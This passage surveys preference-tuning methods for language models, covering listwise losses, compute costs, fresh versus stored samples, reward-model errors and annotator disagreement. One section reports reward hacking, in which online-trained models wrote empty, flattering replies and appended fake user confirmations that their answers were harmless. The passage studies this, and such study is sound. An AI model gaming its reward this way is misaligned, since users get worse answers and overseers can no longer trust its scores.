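A third option is to train on a selected subset of the responses, larger than a pair but smaller than the full list. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind MPO, sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its loss contrasts the highest-scoring response with *k* others, and the paper compares three ways of choosing them.

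- Bottom-K takes the *k* lowest scores.
- Coreset represents each response as a vector that captures its meaning, groups the vectors into *k* clusters and takes the lowest-scoring response in each.
- Opt-Select looks for *k* responses that lie close to as many bad responses as possible.

Opt-Select chooses the set *S* of losers that minimises

$$\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\, \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of responses *i* and *j*. The exponential makes bad responses count more. In the running example, D has a weight of 4.5 and B of 0.6, so the method cares far more about having a loser near D. Gupta and colleagues prove that this choice maximises expected reward if lowering one response's probability also caps the probability of its neighbours. The proof exempts the top response from the cap, which is convenient, because a good answer can easily resemble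 a bad one.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| Bottom-K | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

All three subsets beat the single pair, but the pair used a different loss, so we can't attribute the gap to the extra responses. Among the three subsets, which shared a loss, Coreset beat Bottom-K by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which could be chance, and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard, which is more convincing.

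Gupta and colleagues attribute Coreset's lead to the fact that the lowest-scoring responses often resemble one another, so Bottom-K penalizes one kind of failure several times and misses the rest. Coreset covers every cluster, but some clusters may contain only good answers. In the running example, if B forms a cluster by itself, Coreset selects it as a loser even though its reward is above average.

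### What the extra responses cost

The table gives the total compute for one prompt and one pass over the data, ignoring the prompt's own tokens. The unit is one forward pass over a response. Sampling a response takes about one unit, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another. Training on a response with a DPO-style loss takes about four units: one for the forward pass, two for the backward pass, and one for a forward pass through the reference model.

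| Plan | Sampling and scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 2, train on both | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Sample 8, train on a pair | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Sample 8, train on all | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Sample 200, train on a pair | 400 | 8 | 408 |

Training on all eight responses doubles the total compute compared with training on a pair from the same eight. With 200 samples, sampling and scoring use nearly all the compute. Sampling also takes longer than its share of the compute would imply, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished response all at once. But developers can reuse a stored set of samples in many training runs. Labeling can add compute too. Liu and colleagues used a ranking model that compares two responses at a time, and comparing every pair in a list of eight would take 28 comparisons.

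In Zou and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning took 168 GPU hours with the Plackett-Luce loss, 63 with pairs and 64 with Hard Preference Sampling. The Plackett-Luce runs took only about 2.7 times as long as the runs with pairs. Lists of 100 responses should take about 50 times as long, so the Plackett-Luce runs probably used lists of five or six. If so, the low human rating for that loss is weak evidence about long lists.

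Memory used to be the tighter limit. In a group loss, the push on each response depends on the scores of the others, so a simple implementation holds the intermediate results for the whole group until the backward pass. With groups of 16, this exceeded the memory of Leng and colleagues' GPUs. They solved the problem in three steps:

1. Run every response through the model without storing intermediate results, and record its log-ratio.
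2. Calculate the push on each response from those log-ratios.
3. Treat the pushes as fixed weights, and run the forward and backward passes on the responses separately or in small batches.

For the Plackett-Luce loss in the running example, the second step gives +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08 at the start of training. The third step is SFT weighted by those numbers, and its gradient exactly equals that of the original loss. Peak memory now hardly depends on the group size, but compute still grows with it, and the extra forward pass raises training compute from four units per response to five.

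A fair test of longer lists would give each method the same total budget, draw the winner from the same pool of responses, and tune the learning rate for each method. Training on all eight responses takes 48 units. Developers could use the same 48 units to sample eight responses per prompt and train on only the best pair, either for twice as many prompts or with four passes over the same pairs. The list-size tests by Liu and by Sun instead gave each list size the same number of prompts, which favours longer lists.

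*Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, illustrates how hard it is to match everything. GRPO draws 19,200 samples over 300 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. In two of the comparisons, the fine-tuning arm draws the same number in advance, 192 for each of 100 prompts. In the central comparison, both arms use the same curated set of 73 prompts, but the fine-tuning arm draws only 14,016 samples. Training tokens and steps also differ, because the fine-tuning arm trains only on correct responses, for two to eight passes, while GRPO trains once on every sample. This difference in training is deliberate, since the paper is designed to test learning from failures. The paper also tunes only the fine-tuning arm, over 27 runs, so that a poor baseline can't explain a win for GRPO.

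One small experiment suggests that adding prompts may help more than adding responses per prompt. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO on 65 pairs from prompts that SFT had not used raised the text-overlap score by 0.28 points over SFT. DPO on 325 pairs from only 65 prompts gave no gain, and the best checkpoint was the one before DPO began. The differences are tiny and the model is weak, but repeating the same prompts with slightly different rejected responses appears to have added nothing.

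### What published recipes do

Open recipes mostly use pairs when they train on stored preferences and all the responses sampled for a prompt when they use reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct on stored pairs with a loss that matches reward gaps, according to Sun and colleagues, and later used RLOO for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek used GRPO for DeepSeek-R1. Meta trained Llama 3 on stored preferences but collected a new set in each round.

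For preference tuning, the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes use DPO with log-ratios averaged over tokens, which still takes one winner and one loser. LLM-jp-4, from October 2026, also trains on pairs. The group losses in *GroupDPO* start from the same kind of data as Olmo 3, so a team with a pipeline like Olmo 3's could adopt them without collecting new data.

Sun and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of online training, with several fresh responses per prompt, when a strong reward model or an answer checker is available. For human labels, they recommend repeated rounds of training on stored preferences. In their experiments, online training beat training on stored data by a much larger margin than four responses per prompt beat two.

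### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare lists of responses with different kinds of pairs. Lists look best against a random pair, as in *GroupDPO* and perhaps in Liu and colleagues' test. They gained almost nothing in Sun and colleagues' test, where the pair already included the best sample.

The loss matters at least as much as the number of responses. Liu and colleagues trained on the same eight summaries per prompt with seven losses, and the win rate according to their ranking model ranged from 49% to 91%. The lowest win rate came from a squared loss that fitted each response's label separately. A loss that handles the middle of the list badly can easily waste the information in the extra responses. LiPO-λ may have kept improving with longer lists because it gives little weight to pairs near the bottom, while DPO on all pairs treats the 28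 pairs in a list of eight alike.

In tasks with right and wrong answers, as in *RIFT*'s mathematics experiments, the value of a larger group depends on how hard the prompt is. A group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of such a silent group of size *K* is

$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all responses in a group succeed or all fail is 50% for groups of two and under 1% for groups of eight. At a success rate of 5%, it is 90% for groups of two and 66% for groups of eight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the overall rate at 44% for groups of eight, based on published samples. It also calculates that the average update comes close to that of a very large group with about 10 responses at a success rate of 50%, and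 about 70 at 5%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that groups of two could match groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. Part of the explanation is that the many pairs within one large group largely repeat each other, while 16 samples split into eight pairs still yield about four useful contrasts on prompts of medium difficulty. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) varies the number of samples by prompt, because eight can be too few for a hard question and more than an easy one needs.

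The kind of reward also affects which samples are worth keeping. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) proposes generating many answers and training on the subset whose rewards vary the most, which it proves always consists of some of the highest-reward answers and some of the lowest. With a subset of two, that is the best-worst pair, which did badly in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. Both results can hold because they involve different kinds of reward. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, all the wrong answers share the lowest reward, so a typical mistake is as likely to enter the subset as a bizarre one. With a reward model, the lowest-scoring of 200 samples is the most extreme text.

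## Which model should write the responses, and what if the scores are wrong?

The best of 200 samples depends on the model that generated them and the reward model that scored them. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of the response source using RRHF, which combines a pairwise ranking loss with SFT on the best response. They kept the loss fixed and trained on responses to the HH dialogue prompts from different sources.

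### Learning from the model's own samples

Each list held the two responses from the dataset, four samples from the starting model, or all six. The table shows the average reward of the trained models' answers. The second row is for Alpaca after SFT on the dataset's preferred responses, and the last two columns differ only in the search method that produced the samples.

| Starting model | Before training | Dataset responses only | All six, diverse beam search | All six, plain beam search |
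|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.31 | −1.34 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca after SFT | −1.46 | −1.31 | −1.19 | −1.14 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.31 | −1.02 | −1.03 |

All three models ended at a reward of −1.31 when trained on the dataset's responses alone. That was a large gain for LLaMA but a loss for Alpaca, which already wrote better answers than those in the dataset. Adding Alpaca's own samples raised its reward to −1.02, and training on those samples alone gave −1.08. LLaMA's samples made little difference because most of them were worse than the dataset's responses.

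In all of these runs, the trained model's average reward was within 0.08 of the average reward of the best response in each of its training lists. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF teaches a model to produce in one attempt what previously required picking the best of several. The comparison is slightly inexact because they scored whole training responses but cut test responses off after the first turn of dialogue.

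It also weakens when the process repeats. Yuan and colleagues sampled again from the trained Alpaca model for a second and third round. The scores of the best training responses rose from −0.95 to −0.77 and then −0.65, but the model's score rose only from −1.02 to −0.96 and then −0.94. The gap between the model and its best examples therefore grew from 0.07 to 0.29. The model's last gain, 0.02, is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In 100 comparisons of answers from the first two rounds, people preferred the second round's answer 10 times and called the other 90 ties.

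The responses in a list can also come from several models. Yuan and colleagues trained a model called Wombat on responses from ChatGPT, an InstructGPT model, LLaMA and Alpaca, and used ChatGPT to score them. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 points to 574 for an Alpaca model trained on ChatGPT's responses with SFT. It lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669.

### When every response is poor

If a trained model ends up near the best of its examples, training on a list of poor answers teaches it to write the least poor one. Most list losses don't distinguish such a list from a good one. DPO, Plackett-Luce, InfoNCA and RLOO use only the order of the rewards or the differences between them, so they would make the same updates if A, B, C and D each scored ten points lower, at −8, −9, −10 and −11. SFT on the best response would still imitate A. A minimum score for the best response, like the one in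 LLM-jp-4's filters, removes these lists.

Pan and colleagues similarly prove that DPO provides no training signal for a good response that never appears in the data. In a real network, the probability of such a response can still change, as it did in the likelihood displacement experiments, but the loss does not direct that change toward good responses.

They also derive what DPO converges to when winners and losers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

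$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and the losers come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref and the policy becomes π_w, so it learns to write only as well as the winners. With a lower beta, the policy can write better than the winners. At a beta of 0.1, a feature that is twice as common among winners as among losers gets 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight relative to the reference model. This may explain why Geng and colleagues' models improved when trained on pairs whose winners were no better than the models' own answers. The same exponent would also exaggerate a harmless habit that happened to be more common among winners.

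### Fresh, stored and borrowed responses

In Sun and colleagues' NVIDIA experiments, fresh samples beat stored ones with both the KL and the squared loss and at both model sizes, adding 2 to 18 points to the win rate against the starting model.

Training in rounds provides much of this benefit without sampling at every step. Sun and colleagues also tested this approach, generating a new stored dataset from the latest model for each round. Performance improved with every round, and the advantage of fresh samples over stored ones shrank. After three rounds with fresh samples, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 93.8%, up from 85.5% after one round.

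These models had all gone through SFT on 100,000 responses from a much stronger model, so their own samples were already decent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) included weaker starting models in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored UltraFeedback responses or the model's own samples in each round. The same preference model labeled both kinds of responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

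| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B after SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Stored | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama did best with its own samples throughout. Zephyr did best when it trained on stored responses first and then on its own samples. Phi-2 hardly improved with either, and its own samples made it worse in the first round.

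Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, a model needs diverse responses to learn what the judge prefers, and in the second it needs high-quality ones. The RRHF results, in which LLaMA had the same problem as Zephyr, suggest the simpler explanation that a weak model's best sample is still a poor example. Under either explanation, a team with a weak starting model should begin with better responses from elsewhere and switch to the model's own samples once those are competitive.

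*CroCo* (2026), which studies preference tuning across languages, tested training on responses from a smaller model. DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own samples beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from the 3-billion-parameter aya model, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many were zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality. The aya responses worked well for training aya, but they may still have been too weak to improve a model three times aya's size, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

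### How old can a sample be?

Reinforcement learning systems have a milder version of this problem. Many now run asynchronously, with some machines generating responses while others update the policy, so a response can be several updates old when the trainer uses it.

*DORA* (2026) describes one such system and reports that slight staleness barely affects response quality. Fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time and responses one update old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems produce longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. The median stale response had 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh responses. The analysis did not measure how well a policy learns from stale responses.

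In tests, models learn less well from samples as the samples get older. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on the age of samples, and looser limits slowed progress during the first 400 steps. In *GAC* (2026), training on fresh samples averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks, while two methods designed for stale data finished 4 to 5 points lower with samples 16 updates old. The paper's correction, which controls how gradients align, reached 53.7% with samples of that age. With samples 32 updates old, plain GRPO collapsed. A fixed dataset becomes far older than this over a full training run, but losses that fit a stored target don't use the probability ratios that make old samples a problem for GRPO.

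### Raising the score without improving the answer

Training on fresh samples can raise the reward while making the responses worse. Yuan and colleagues also ran RRHF with online sampling, replacing the sampling model with the current policy every 32 training steps. The average reward rose to 0.34, compared with −1.24 for the dataset's preferred responses, but the answers were friendly and empty, full of thanks and offers of further help. Their perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose from about 14 in the ordinary runs to 63.78.

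Online models also often kept writing after their answers, adding a fake exchange in which the user confirmed that the response was harmless and helpful. Yuan and colleagues scored only the text before this exchange.

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the measured reward after real quality has stopped improving. It begins with selection. Suppose the measured reward is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The response with the highest measured reward among *n* then has an expected advantage in true quality of

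$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where *c*ₙ is the expected best of *n* standard normal values, 1.42 for *n* = 8. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of eight looks 2.0 points better than average but is only 1.0 point better. Half of the apparent gain is error.

With errors this well behaved, choosing from more samples still helps. Quality falls when a few errors are very large, which is most likely on kinds of text missing from the reward model's training data. A stored list of responses may contain no such text. An online policy generates some by chance, and when it scores highly, training makes the policy generate more of it, which is then used for further training.

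The KL penalty limits how far this can go. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against any other response in the optimal policy by 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Yuan and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 from the reward before ranking. If the average token probability of a 100-token canned reply rose from 0.37 to nearly 1, its log-probability would rise by about 100 and the penalty would lower its reward by one point.

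With the penalty, the reward was −0.86 and the perplexity 19.76. This is the paper's best result that doesn't come from obviously exploiting the reward model, but the only evidence of its quality is still the reward model's score. Online training took about 30 hours, compared with 4 to 6 for training on stored samples, and needed a reference model, which RRHF was meant to avoid.

### One wrong score, four kinds of loss

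Reward models also score some responses in stored lists wrongly, and the effect depends on the loss. Suppose D is one of those empty, friendly replies, and the reward model scores it 6 instead of −1. Or suppose it scores A, the best response, −6 instead of 2. The table gives the initial pushes on A and D, with beta at 1.

| Method | Correct scores: A | D | D overrated: A | D | A underrated: A | D |
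|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best only | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce ranking | +0.75 | −1.08 | +0.42 | +0.75 | −1.08 | −0.08 |
| Exponential weights | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.97 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Reward minus list average | +1.50 | −1.50 | −0.25 | +3.75 | −4.50 | +0.50 |

Best-only training is very sensitive to an overrated response, because it then trains on that response alone. Exponential weights are almost as sensitive, because they exponentiate the error in the score. A higher beta would reduce this sensitivity, but the model would also imitate more mediocre responses. An underrated response does little harm under either method, because both ignore A and train mostly on B, which is nearly as good.

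The full ranking limits the damage from an overrated response. D moves to the top of the ranking, but A still goes up, and a score of 600 would do no more harm than a score of 6. But if A, the best response, is underrated, the ranking loss pushes it down as hard as it would normally push down the worst.

Subtracting the average is the method most sensitive to scores that are too high or too low, because one extreme score shifts the average used for every response. Overrating D turns A's weight negative, and underrating A makes D's weight positive. GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits the size of the weights, since no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3, or about 1.73, but it doesn't correct their signs.

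A longer list is more likely to contain a poor response that the reward model overrates enough to rank first. If each poor response has a 2% chance of being overrated that much, the chance that at least one is overrated is 15% in a list of eight poor responses and 73% in a list of 64. With lists of 64, a method that trains only on the top-scoring response would therefore learn from the reward model's mistakes on most prompts.

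### How good does the reward model have to be?

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA directly measured how much an imperfect reward model hurts training. They treated the Nemotron reward model's judgments as ground truth, trained a second reward model on its preferences, and used the second one to score fresh samples. They then used the Nemotron model to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The online columns are for the KL loss.

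| Model | DPO on stored pairs | Fresh samples, true judge's scores | Fresh samples, learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70.5% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 70B | 81.7% | 85.7% | 52.9% |

Replacing the true judge with a learned copy removed most of the gain at 8 billion parameters and nearly all of it at 70 billion. During training, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The table may overstate how well the learned model works, because the researchers chose checkpoints using the true judge's scores, which a team relying on a learned model wouldn't have.

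The most useful comparison is DPO, which learned from the same judge's preferences without a separate reward model and did far better. When a team has only preferences, a stored-data method can therefore beat online training, even though online training wins easily when the scores are right. Sun and colleagues describe their reward model as naively trained, so a better one would narrow the gap.

### Training as if the ranking might be wrong

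A loss can also allow for mistakes in the labels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Plackett-Luce loss and assumes that an adversary may tamper with each ranking. The original ranking has a probability of 1, and the adversary can move up to ρ of that probability to other rankings of the same responses. The possible results form the uncertainty set, which is every distribution over rankings within a total variation distance of ρ from the label. The model trains on the one with the highest loss.

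The expected loss is linear in these probabilities, so the adversary does best by moving all of ρ to the single ranking with the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\tau} L_{\text{PL}}(\tau)$$

Sorting the responses from lowest log-ratio to highest gives the worst ranking, so there is no need to check all 24 rankings of four responses or all 40,320 of eight. The Plackett-Luce loss adds up, over rounds, the logarithm of the total exponentiated score of the responses not yet ranked, then subtracts the sum of all the scores. The subtracted sum is the same for every ranking, so only the logarithms matter. They add up to the most when the high-scoring responses, those with high log-ratios, are ranked last.

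Suppose that after training, the log-ratios of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The ordinary loss is 1.16, and the loss for the reversed order is 7.16. With ρ at 0.05, the robust loss is 1.46. Widening the gaps further would lower the ordinary loss but raise the reversed-order loss, so the robust loss discourages too much confidence in any ranking.

With two responses, the robust loss equals cDPO with a 5% chance that the label is wrong, as long as the policy agrees with the label. It stops pushing the log-ratios apart once they differ by about 2.9. If the policy disagrees with the label, the worst ranking is the label itself, so the correction disappears and the push is the same as in ordinary DPO. The method therefore stops a model from fitting doubtful labels too closely, but it doesn't give less weight to labels that look wrong.

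Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses with two kinds of deliberate error. One swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and the other moves a lower-ranked response to first place. The table gives Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) on correct test rankings for Qwen3-8B.

| Training labels | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
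|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close neighbours swapped in 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close neighbours swapped in all lists | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| False winner in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| False winner in all lists | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The robust loss with ρ at 0.05 did best whenever there were errors, but usually by less than 0.01. Differences this small could be noise, since the smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.284 in one experiment and 0.261 in another with the same settings (correct labels and ρ at 0.10). The gain was clear only when every list had a false winner, and even then the model ordered only 57% of pairs correctly. With ρ at 0.10, the robust loss did worse than plain Plackett-Luce in every row.

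Using the whole list helped more than the correction did. Plackett-Luce beat DPO on pairs in all five rows. The difference was largest in a test on Qwen2.5-7B with false winners in 40% of lists, where DPO scored 0.138 and Plackett-Luce scored 0.341. A false winner ruins the only pair DPO trains on, but the full list still contains correct comparisons among the other responses.

Wu and colleagues also tried online training, with a reward model ranking either two or four fresh samples. GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-8B's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 25.0% of the time after training on two samples and 23.8% after training on four. With ρ at 0.05, these figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. The larger gain with four samples fits the idea that longer lists need more protection from ranking errors. But with four samples, a ρ of 0.02 gave only 24.2% and 0.10 gave 25.8%, so the size of the gain depended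 on the choice of ρ.

### When people disagree

Robust training treats every departure from the label as an error. Some departures are real differences of opinion, and averaging them can produce a ranking that nobody holds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, model rankings as coming from *k* groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce model:

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\tau \mid x)$$

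Here α_c is the share of rankings that come from group *c*. Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each group is to have produced each ranking. The second trains a small set of added parameters for each group, weighting the rankings by those estimates.

Short rankings can make it impossible to tell which groups of judges exist. Suppose half of the judges in one population rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. If each judge ranks only two or three of the responses, the two populations produce identical data. Judges have to rank all four before we can tell whether those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In general, a mixture of *k* Plackett-Luce models can't be recovered from rankings of 2*k* − 1 responses or fewer, so pairs can't identify even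 two groups.

Li and colleagues lengthen the lists by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them, unranked, below the judged ones. They prove that such lists can identify the groups. But the proof requires the probabilities of rankings in which any response could rank first, and the training data always put the generated ones last. No judge compared the generated responses, so they can't add information about what people prefer.

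The method still worked well on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. One test treated UltraFeedback's four rating criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, as four groups, using only prompts on which the criteria disagreed. The method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right group, compared with 25% for guessing and 27.2% for the best mixture of pairwise models. It ordered 75.0% of response pairs correctly, compared with 58.2% for DPO and 63.3% for LiPO. Modeling the disagreement mattered more than using lists, since pair accuracy fell to 65.5% with a single group but only to 71.6% when the rankings were split into pairs. Leaving out the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%.

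A second test used pairwise choices from 12 simulated demographic profiles, and the method identified the right profile 57.1% of the time. The prompts or responses must have revealed the profiles, because the choices alone can't explain this accuracy. A comparison of two texts has only two outcomes, so it can distinguish at most two profiles. If each profile were equally likely to have judged any given pair, no method could get more than 2 in 12 right, or 17%. Li and colleagues warn that their method might learn spurious links between preferences and demographics, and this result is a reason to take that warning seriously.

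### What a single order hides

Sometimes no ranking fits the majority's preferences. Suppose three judges rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes gives all three responses the same score, as it would if the judges had no preferences. It therefore predicts that each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although each vote was two to one.

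Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector for each response. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle between them:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

With A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. The model still processes each response only once, so the computation grows with the number of responses, not the number of pairs.

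The researchers used UltraFeedback's criteria to build four datasets of cyclic preferences. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50% and 63%. Giving each response a single score puts three responses in an order, which can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the best possible accuracy with such scores is about 67%. Because the cycles were deliberate, the test shows what the model can represent but doesn't measure how often real judges produce cycles.

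Training a policy reduces each response to a single number again. Zhang and colleagues sample several responses, average each one's log-odds against the list, and fit the policy's log-ratios to these averages. If three responses form a perfect cycle, every average is zero, so the policy keeps its current mix of them, which is reasonable when none is best.

The practical gains are less clear. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a raw win rate of 41.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.6% when a Bradley-Terry model supplied the scores. The preference-model version's answers were also 65% longer, and the Bradley-Terry version led 40.4% to 39.0% on length-corrected win rate.
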